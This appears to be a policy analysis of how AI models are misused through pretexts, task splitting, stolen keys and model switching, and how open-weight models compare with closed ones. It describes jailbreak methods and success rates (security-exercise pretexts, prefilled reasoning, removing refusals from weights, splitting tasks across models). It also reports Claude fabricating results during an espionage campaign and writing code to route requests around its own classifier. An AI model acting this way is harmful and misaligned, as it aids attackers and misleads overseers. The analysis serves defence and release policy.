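Spies, criminals and propagandists have misused closed models, mostly without the elaborate attacks that researchers test. In many of the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have caught and reported, the user asked directly, lied about the purpose, split the task into small pieces or used someone else's account.

### The routes that companies have recorded

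The largest collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two OpenAI reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), add cases of scams and covert propaganda. The table gives one example of each route.

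| Route | Example | Reported by | What limited or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Operators in China had ChatGPT write posts against US data centres | OpenAI | ChatGPT refused personal attacks on a dissident; bans |
| False pretext | A weapons designer in China posed as a US defence manufacturer | Anthropic | Ban |
| Splitting the task | An Iranian malware developer broke projects into harmless-looking web tasks | Anthropic | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests; bans |
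| Copied prompt | A Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual with a role-play prompt for Claude | Anthropic | Bans |
| Stolen access | A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys | Anthropic | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
| Automated search | An AI lab tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique | Anthropic | Claude's safeguards rejected most attempts |
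| Optimized token string | None in the cases discussed here | – | – |
| Open model | Chinese law enforcement used locally run models against critics | OpenAI | OpenAI could ban only the ChatGPT account |

Plain requests often worked because the task was ordinary. Scam workers in Cambodia used ChatGPT mainly to write and translate messages, and some gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking it for tax advice. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each exchange looked like normal role play, so the studio didn't need a jailbreak.

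Users sometimes got past Claude's refusals by rewording their requests. A user with links to Chinese police asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, and Claude declined. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

Splitting a task seems to work for a similar reason, since each request contains less that could trigger the safeguards. The Iranian developer's smaller, later requests met less consistent resistance than the direct ones. In four weapons projects that Anthropic describes, the users spread the work over many sessions to hide its purpose. Other users also spread their work over multiple accounts. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*, one Russian-speaking group registered a temporary email address for each ChatGPT session and made one small improvement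 to its malware per session. OpenAI (2025) describes another Russian-speaking operator who ran several accounts through proxies. IT Brew (2025) reported that the models refused that operator's clearly malicious requests.

Stolen API keys also help attackers by making banned accounts easier to replace and harder to link to one person. The hacktivist rotated stolen keys so that the campaign's requests mixed with those of the keys' real owners, who paid the bill.

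Of these cases, the 12,000-request test comes closest to the automated searches that researchers run. The lab wanted Claude's hidden reasoning as training data, not help with a weapon or a crime. It tried many techniques, found a few that worked and used those in a larger campaign, much as FAR.AI tested random combinations and kept the successful ones. The lab tested on Claude itself, and an open surrogate would have been little use because the measures that hide Claude's reasoning exist only on Anthropic's servers.

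None of this shows how common each route is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the activity using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and found that 67% of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. The catalogue covers what attackers do to their victims, so the figures don't show how many users had to get past Claude's safeguards, or how they did it. The largest category in the data, "defense evasion", refers to hiding from the victim's security software.

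### An espionage campaign built on a false pretext

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Their own software broke each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences.

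With that pretext in place, Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

Anthropic noticed the group's sustained activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. By then the group had already got into several networks.

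Practising on an open model would have changed this outcome little. The pretext was simple enough to find without a long search, and the hacking still had to run through Claude, at several operations per second. The number of techniques wouldn't have made GTG-1002 stand out. Guru and colleagues counted 30, about as many as for each of dozens of accounts they rated a medium risk.

### Biologists who went around a classifier

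CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover biological misuse of Claude partly because it runs the model itself. Anthropic describes five such cases, and the first shows what happens when a strong classifier works.

In May 2026, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. They presented themselves as civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

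Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. Its developers sent the traffic through servers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, meaning nobody stores the content of prompts and replies. They had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days. The developers then rebuilt the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

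The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original request, but the research continued, and Claude later helped edit papers that described the changes to the virus as losses of function. The safeguard worked on the requests it recognised, but the users got help from more permissive models or rephrased the work. Anthropic doesn't say whether those models were open or closed.

The other four cases also involved little or no jailbreaking:

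- A researcher planning experiments on bird flu worked for weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, older or smaller models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the project aimed to weaken a virus.
- Two researchers redesigned toxins and venoms largely unhindered, since the classifier targets known biological weapons and this work also had medical uses.

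Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, but they all clearly broke its rules on where people may use Claude. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases are therefore better evidence of how people get around access controls than of how many are building weapons.

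### Switching to another model

The biology platform's fallback is an example of the model-switching that Timm and colleagues warned about. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI developer Zhipu also switched models. It tried to collect training data on hacking from Claude Fable, gave up because of the cyber safeguards, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these two models expressly because they considered the safeguards weaker.

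OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) listed the use of several models as a trend among misusers, and some of those models are open. A user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models that were mostly Chinese.

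Anthropic found a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, and connected that model to targeting software that Claude had helped to build. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models. Banning the consultant stopped Claude's help with the design but left the system running.

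In these cases an open model did part of the job itself. Neither company describes anyone using one to develop a jailbreak for a closed model. People with access to open models also sometimes still use closed ones. The operators who wrote against US data centres used ChatGPT, although Chinese influence campaigns had open models available, and OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose it.

### People who sell access

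Some offenders buy access to AI models through resellers instead of dealing with the AI company directly. The poxvirus application came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Criminals also sell what the models produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

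A service's name is poor evidence of which model it runs. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access, but secretly sent requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, of forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One person who thought they were using Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of an individual in Chengdu. A count of offenders who say they use an open model could therefore include some who were using a closed one.

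Altered open models are easy to get without going through a seller. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models modified to remove their refusals. That number measures supply, and several entries may be versions of the same model. Hobbyists, researchers and criminals all download them.

Jailbreaking skills may also spread through teaching. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The paper doesn't describe the techniques or how well they worked. The Chinese bureau's manual is better documented and shows how one working prompt can reach a whole office of people who could not have written it.

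### What the records leave out

Companies learn only about misuse that passes through their own systems, so they don't see what attackers do entirely on open models. Anthropic notes that it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude, and OpenAI's June 2025 report called the company only one part of the world of AI. OpenAI found out about the locally run models in China because a user pasted internal reports into ChatGPT.

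Companies' records of how their closed models are used also have gaps. Zero data retention removes the content of conversations, and traffic from stolen keys is recorded under an innocent customer's name. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably overrepresents people who used Claude heavily compared with those who needed one answer. The share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

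Anthropic also reports that only one of its published misuse cases, which involved collecting training data, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. It attributes the absence of malicious cyber activity on these models to strong safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so offenders had much less time to misuse it than the older models, and Anthropic had less time to catch them.

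Outsiders can check few of these claims. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable statements without question. But some cases have independent support. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and Microsoft separately described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to Russian spies.

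### Would a replayed attack show up?

If a user practises a jailbreak on an open model first, the closed model's company sees few failed attempts that might expose the user. Even if it caught the user, it could not tell from the prompt where the jailbreak was developed. A practised conversation might look the same as the false pretexts in the table, and GTG-1002 could have rehearsed its story on another model without Anthropic knowing. Token strings would be easier to recognise, so their absence from the published cases is somewhat stronger evidence that misusers are not using them.

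A simple calculation shows how little the absence of replayed attacks proves about how often they happen. Let *s* be the true share of misuse cases that involve one. Let *k* be the chance that a company catches, recognises and publishes such a case, divided by the chance that it catches and publishes any other case. The expected share of replayed attacks among published cases is then

$$q = \frac{sk}{sk + 1 - s}$$

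and the chance that *n* published cases include none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, if the cases are independent. Suppose that 20% of misuse involves a replayed attack. If such cases were as likely to be published as the rest (*k* = 1), the chance of finding none among 30 would be about 0.1%. If they were one-twentieth as likely (*k* = 0.05), *q* would be 1.2% and the chance of finding none would be about 69%. Nobody knows the real value of *k*. Long campaigns would raise it, because heavy use can expose an offender whatever jailbreak they started with, but the company would still have to work out how they had developed the jailbreak.

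The records are stronger evidence about what offenders need. State-backed hackers, propagandists and weapons designers got substantial help from closed models by using pretexts and splitting up tasks. Trying these methods takes almost no effort, so open weights could have saved them very little. The biology platform's developers had a better reason to practise jailbreaks on an open-weight model, since Claude's classifier kept blocking their customers' requests, but they sent those requests to a different model instead.

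## When an open model can do the job itself

Jailbreaking a closed model is worth the effort only if the attacker can't get equally good help from an open model that won't refuse. The choice depends on each model's capability, running cost and reliability, and on who can see what the attacker does with it.

For a long time, closed models were clearly more capable than open-weight ones. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. In August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came much closer to the best closed models.

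### GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders. The model could build complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether GLM-5.3 could do the same.

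ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic counted only complete exploits. In a harder internal test of 100 tasks, the model had to take full control of an open-source program's execution. The table combines results from *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

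| Model | Weights | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Success on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 56 of 410 | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 50 of 410 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | – | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | – | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | open | – | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | – | 0% |

The difference between 50 and 56 exploits could be chance. The harder test produced very few successes. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would still score zero on 100 tasks about once in 20 tests, so Kimi K3's zero alone doesn't show that it is much worse than GLM-5.3, though four models scoring zero is more convincing.

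Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 directly. In one session, it found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the session took a day but less than an hour of the researcher's attention. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two known Chrome flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The session would have cost $20.40 at Zhipu's API prices.

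Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous.

### A wider gap in other tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic's. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best American models. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American score was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best American score was 44.4%.

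CAISI's and Anthropic's scores can both be right because the two organisations scored and compared models differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American result on each test, which may have come from a newer model than Mythos Preview.

CAISI has no product to sell, but it does have a reason to stress the gap. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary presented CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Anthropic, by contrast, has a reason to stress the danger. Both still found GLM-5.3 to be a strong hacking model.

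The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack, in which each step depends on the one before. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The scenarios weren't identical, but the difference is large. GLM-5.3 seems closest to the frontier at exploiting a single known flaw and further behind at long attacks.

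### Removing the refusals

According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and protected it with systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model privately gets the refusal training but can leave out the screening and monitoring.

Anthropic easily overcame the training in a simulated setting, where it tried each of three methods 50 times. Telling the model that it was taking part in a security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning, as though it had already agreed to help, worked 92% of the time. Removing the refusals from the weights worked every time.

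Safeguarded Claude models resisted the false pretext, and the other two methods aren't available to someone who uses Claude through its API. However, the GTG-1002 hackers used a very similar pretext successfully against Claude in 2025.

GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before Anthropic altered it. Afterwards, it refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of requests in three harmful sets, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Tom's Hardware reports a 6% refusal rate, which matches the average of those three figures. The altered model did as well as the original on science questions and scored only a few percent lower on some cyber tests.

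Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of graphics-card time on the alteration, worth roughly $4,400. Vonk also reports Anthropic's estimate that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Only one person has to pay this, because others can download the altered model. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

For hacking, an attacker may not need an altered copy. The official version of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90% refusal rate if the scenarios looked like professional security work. CAISI noticed the same weakness in GLM-5.2, which helped develop exploits without being jailbroken. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. It may have resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but as NIST (2026) points out,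 that matters little once users host a model themselves.

### Hardware and privacy

GLM-5.3 is free to download but needs expensive hardware. The model Zhipu released has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 320 gigabytes, which would require 14 consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

An attacker can rent the hardware instead. Tom's Hardware puts the price of eight suitable data-centre cards at about $30 an hour, and calculates that producing 100 million tokens would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422. That assumes the machine generates a single stream of text at 100 tokens per second. Such machines usually serve many requests at once and process input much faster than they generate output, so the cost per token could be far lower.

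If the rented machine ran as fast as Zhipu's servers, the Flash session would take eight hours and cost about $240, roughly twelve times the API price. The extra $220 or so buys privacy and the freedom to alter the model.

Renting a machine to run an open model can be cheap compared with jailbreaking a closed one. FAR.AI's lower bound for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200, which would pay for about 470 hours on the rented machine. Its average for Grok 4.5 is $58, which would pay for less than two hours, so an attacker satisfied with Grok 4.5 might save money by jailbreaking it.

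Open models don't always cost less to use. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But by June 2026, GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 while performing comparably on tasks that involve using tools, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

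Self-hosting a model also gives attackers privacy, because no AI company sees the prompts or answers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this removes a serious obstacle for attackers who want a model to work on a long hacking task. He expects an underground market in access to open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords.

Such a market would spare criminals the work of running the hardware, but they would have to trust the seller. They might hesitate to do so, because the group that sold fake "Claude" access stole its customers' login details.

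### How reliable is the help?

An unreliable model can still be useful if the attacker can easily check its work. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of its attempts on ExploitBench. If every flaw were equally hard, it would need about eight attempts per success, and running each exploit automatically would show which one worked. Biology has no such quick test. Someone who gets a flawed laboratory procedure may waste weeks on it, and a beginner may never find the mistake. A closed model's lead in accuracy therefore helps an attacker more in biology than a similar lead would in hacking.

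Benchmark scores may also exaggerate how well GLM-5.3 handles new problems. To test the model, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked it to find them. Remembering code from its training helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes by giving it an early clue. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change without understanding why it is dangerous. The same problem could affect CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Zhipu claimed a CyberGym score of 84.5%, higher than Fable 5's or GPT-5.6 Sol's.

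Memorisation can't explain everything, because the browser flaws in Anthropic's session were new. Irregular also found memorised code in closed models' answers, so it is unclear how memorisation affects the comparison between open and closed models.

GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. An attacker might not care about that rule, but a model that ignores restrictions is also risky for its user. For example, it might give the attacker away by ignoring an instruction to stay quiet on a victim's network.

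### How far open models lag

Most estimates of the lag come from matching a new open model with an older closed one of similar ability and counting the months between their releases.

| Evaluator | Kind of task | Open model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Other cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
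| CAISI | All tasks combined | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Anthropic | Building exploits | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 months |

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models generally lag closed ones by about four months. Irregular's results suggest a longer lag for multi-stage attacks. Among closed models, Irregular first saw the kind of progress GLM-5.3 made in GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

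Outside cybersecurity, the evidence is thinner. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that open models typically scored between Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos class on simulated tasks in intelligence work and weapons development. Anthropic still considers many of these open models capable enough to cause concern.

The lag between closed and open models may be short in one field and longer in others. Zhipu had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks specifically to train it to find vulnerabilities. An open model might catch up much more slowly in a field where its developer makes no such effort or leaves dangerous material out of the training data.

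### Why four months can matter

Capability doesn't rise evenly, so four months can contain a large jump or almost none. The UK AI Security Institute says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later but only matched models from before those jumps. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on Anthropic's harder exploit test. In June, an attacker could not get Mythos Preview's capabilities from GLM-5.2.

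GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap in August. By early September OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, and a new gap had opened.

In hacking, the delay also gives defenders time to fix flaws. Selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out. If they fix a flaw in that time, attackers can't use a later open model to exploit it on an updated system. An attacker who had jailbroken an equally capable model in April could have exploited many of those flaws before defenders fixed them.

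But attackers can only jailbreak a model they can access. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to vetted users, and OpenAI similarly restricts Astra's full cyber capabilities. For most attackers, the relevant comparison is between GLM-5.3 and the strongest publicly available closed model. The gap between those two may be smaller than the one CAISI measured.

The gap is larger for attackers without data-centre hardware, because the lag estimates above describe the best open models, and none of those fits on an ordinary home computer. A small open model can write a phishing email or a jailbreak prompt, but GLM-5.3's results don't show whether a small model can build an exploit. Even Kimi K3, which is much larger, scored zero on the harder exploit test. An attacker limited to small models therefore has more reason to jailbreak a closed one.

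### What a jailbreak costs the closed model

CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. Attackers can't switch them off, and the jailbreaks they use instead may make the model less capable.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss without grading harmful answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, then jailbroke the models and checked how many answers were still correct. Accuracy fell by 92% in the worst case, but by far less with some jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues later measured mean losses of 7.7% for Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice questions and 40% on a longer task.

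How much loss the attacker can accept depends on the alternative. If *c* is the closed model's score without safeguards and *o* is the open model's, the closed model loses its advantage when the jailbreak destroys a share

$$\ell^{*} = 1 - \frac{o}{c}$$

of its score. The table applies this to the results for GLM-5.3.

| Test | Closed model | GLM-5.3 | Loss that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
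| ExploitBench, Anthropic's count | 13.7% | 12.2% | 11% |
| ExploitBench, CAISI's count | 100% | 61.1% | 39% |
| ExploitGym, CAISI's count | 44.4% | 9.4% | 79% |

A loss of 7.7% would leave the closed model ahead of GLM-5.3 on all three tests, though only narrowly on the first. A loss of 40% would put it behind GLM-5.3 on the first test and roughly level on the second. On ExploitGym it would still score about 27%, nearly three times GLM-5.3's score.

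Nobody has measured the loss on these tests, so these are only illustrations. They suggest that a jailbreak is most worthwhile for the hardest tasks, where the open model rarely succeeds. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals would also lower its score, by a few percent at most on the evidence so far.

How much a jailbreak degrades the model's answer also depends on the method. Methods that scatter the request through a longer text, like the two that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4, make the model do extra work to understand the request. A plausible cover story needs no decoding and probably degrades the answer less. An attacker may therefore get past a strong classifier only with a method that makes the answer much worse.

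### Using both kinds of model together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how an attacker can split a task, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable closed model and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weaker open one. The closed model never receives a request it would refuse, so the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak it.

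A made-up example shows why this can work much better than either model alone. A task has ten steps, and the attacker needs all of them to succeed. Seven are hard but look harmless, and three are easy but obviously malicious. The open model succeeds on 60% of the hard steps and 90% of the easy ones. The closed model succeeds on 95% of the hard steps but refuses the malicious ones. If the steps are independent, the open model completes the whole task with probability

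$$0.6^7 \times 0.9^3 \approx 2\%$$

and the closed model never does. Together they succeed with probability

$$0.95^7 \times 0.9^3 \approx 51\%$$

Combining the models helps because the task has many hard steps, and small differences in reliability compound across them. If the open model also succeeded on 95% of these steps, the attacker would gain nothing from using the closed one. Better open models therefore make the combination less necessary, though they also make it easier to set up.

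Combining the models also requires a task that can be split so that no step is both hard and suspicious. Building an exploit for a known flaw may involve such a step, and the attacker must then choose between a jailbreak and the open model. Cases that companies have caught, such as the Chinese defence researcher who used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, suggest that many tasks can be split this way.

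Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for this kind of misuse in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. They collected questions that leading models consistently refuse and weaker open models can't answer. Splitting these questions into harmless-looking parts was an effective way to get help with them. Because no single request reveals the attacker's goal, Brown and colleagues recommend defences that look at a user's requests together. These defences would catch less misuse if the attacker spread the parts over several accounts or companies.

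An attacker can use a closed model's answers to harmless questions to make an open model better at harmful tasks. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training open models on a safeguarded model's answers narrowed their gap to an unrestricted frontier model by about 40% on hazardous chemistry tasks. The closed model's provider cannot monitor or withdraw the resulting open model.

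## What follows for releasing open weights

A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, so it has to judge the risks beforehand. People may misuse the open model directly, or they may use it to attack closed models. Direct misuse should count for far more in most release decisions.

### How the two dangers compare

Direct misuse of open-weight models is well documented. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

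Jailbreaks developed on an open model and used on a closed one seem to be a smaller danger than direct misuse of open models, because more has to go right for the attacker. The jailbreak has to work on the closed model and get past its classifiers, and the closed model has to be more useful than the open one. Direct misuse requires only a capable open model that doesn't refuse. None of the misuse cases discussed earlier involved a jailbreak transferred from an open model to a closed one, but this is weak evidence because such attacks leave few traces.

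The balance also depends on how capable the open model is. Attackers can use a very capable one directly for harmful work, so they have less reason to jailbreak a closed model. A weak one does less damage directly, and attackers who have nothing better gain more from jailbreaking a closed model. But they already have plenty of weak models to practise on, so releasing another may not help them much.

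### What one more release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what society already faces from closed models and older technology, such as web search. The paper proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk and reviews studies of seven kinds of misuse. Attacks on closed models aren't among the seven, but the same steps work for them.

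| Step | Applied to attacks on closed models |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A moderately skilled attacker develops jailbreaks on an open model and sends them to a closed one |
| Existing risk without open models | People and query-only programs already jailbreak closed models |
| Existing defences | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account bans |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Private practice hides failed attempts, but nobody has shown publicly that it defeats the strongest classifiers |
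| Ease of defending against the new risk | The company can change its closed model and classifiers at any time |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Attackers may keep successful methods secret, and most studies used older or weakly defended targets |

Kapoor and colleagues found that only one of the seven studies covered all six steps. They also assessed two cases themselves. They rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, and as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made these much easier for non-experts to produce. Their rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, well before GLM-5.3 found new browser flaws.

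The US Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency took a similar approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counts a risk as marginal only if three conditions hold:

- Open weights make the risk greater than closed weights do.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models.
- When the question is whether to restrict a future release, that release would add to the risk from models that are already open.

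The third condition matters most here. Let *R*_old be all the routes to a jailbreak before a release, including those that use existing open models, and *R*_new the routes that the new model adds. The release lowers the attacker's expected cost by

$$\Delta U = \min_{r \in R_{\text{old}}} C(r) \; - \; \min_{r \in R_{\text{old}} \cup R_{\text{new}}} C(r)$$

Releasing another open-weight model gives attackers no extra help in jailbreaking closed models unless it offers a cheaper route than every existing one. In the earlier example of 50 ordinary harmful requests to GPT-5, practising on gpt-oss-120B cut the cost from $525 to $108, if accounts cost a dollar each. A later open model that halved the $100 hardware cost would save the attacker only another $50.

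Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. For attacks on closed models, the savings from successive releases add up to the total uplift *U*, which can't exceed the cost of the cheapest attack without open weights. That limit is about $100 or less for Grok 4.5 but at least $29,000 for Anthropic's production classifiers on the earlier assumptions, so accumulated savings matter mainly for well-defended targets. Direct misuse has no such limit, because a more capable release can let people do things they couldn't do before, however much they spent.

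NTIA cautions against using low marginal risk to justify releasing an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe ones already exist. It also applies the marginal test to benefits, so another small model that resembles existing ones adds little benefit for researchers and defenders, even if it also adds little risk.

How much a new open model helps attackers depends on how it compares with the best surrogate they already have. Attacks developed on Qwen3-8B almost never worked on gpt-oss-120B, so another model like Qwen3-8B would hardly help anyone attack a well-defended target. A better-defended open model could help more, as gpt-oss-120B did. That is still a poor reason to release models with weak refusals, because refusals stop casual misuse and attackers who want a well-defended model to practise on already have gpt-oss-120B.

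### An open sibling of a closed model

Bengio and colleagues think attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models. These flaws are harder to find on the closed model itself because its provider controls and monitors access. NTIA made the same point in 2024, noting that open models are easier to manipulate and "can share properties with closed models".

It is less clear how similar two models must be for attacks to carry over. Attacks on a public model often work on fine-tuned versions of it, so a company that sells such a version should take this risk seriously. There is weaker evidence that attacks carry over better between models from the same company, since attacks practised on OpenAI's gpt-oss worked about as well on Google's models as on OpenAI's own.

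A company with both an open candidate and a closed product can test before release how much the candidate would help attackers jailbreak the product. It could give red-teamers equal budgets to develop attacks on the candidate, on the best existing open model, and directly on the closed product. If those attacks then succeeded against the closed product 40%, 35% and 30% of the time, the candidate would add five percentage points to what attackers could already achieve with the existing open model. The company should also count the failed attempts each method would leave in its logs, because an attacker's main gain from an open model can be making those attempts where the company can't see them.

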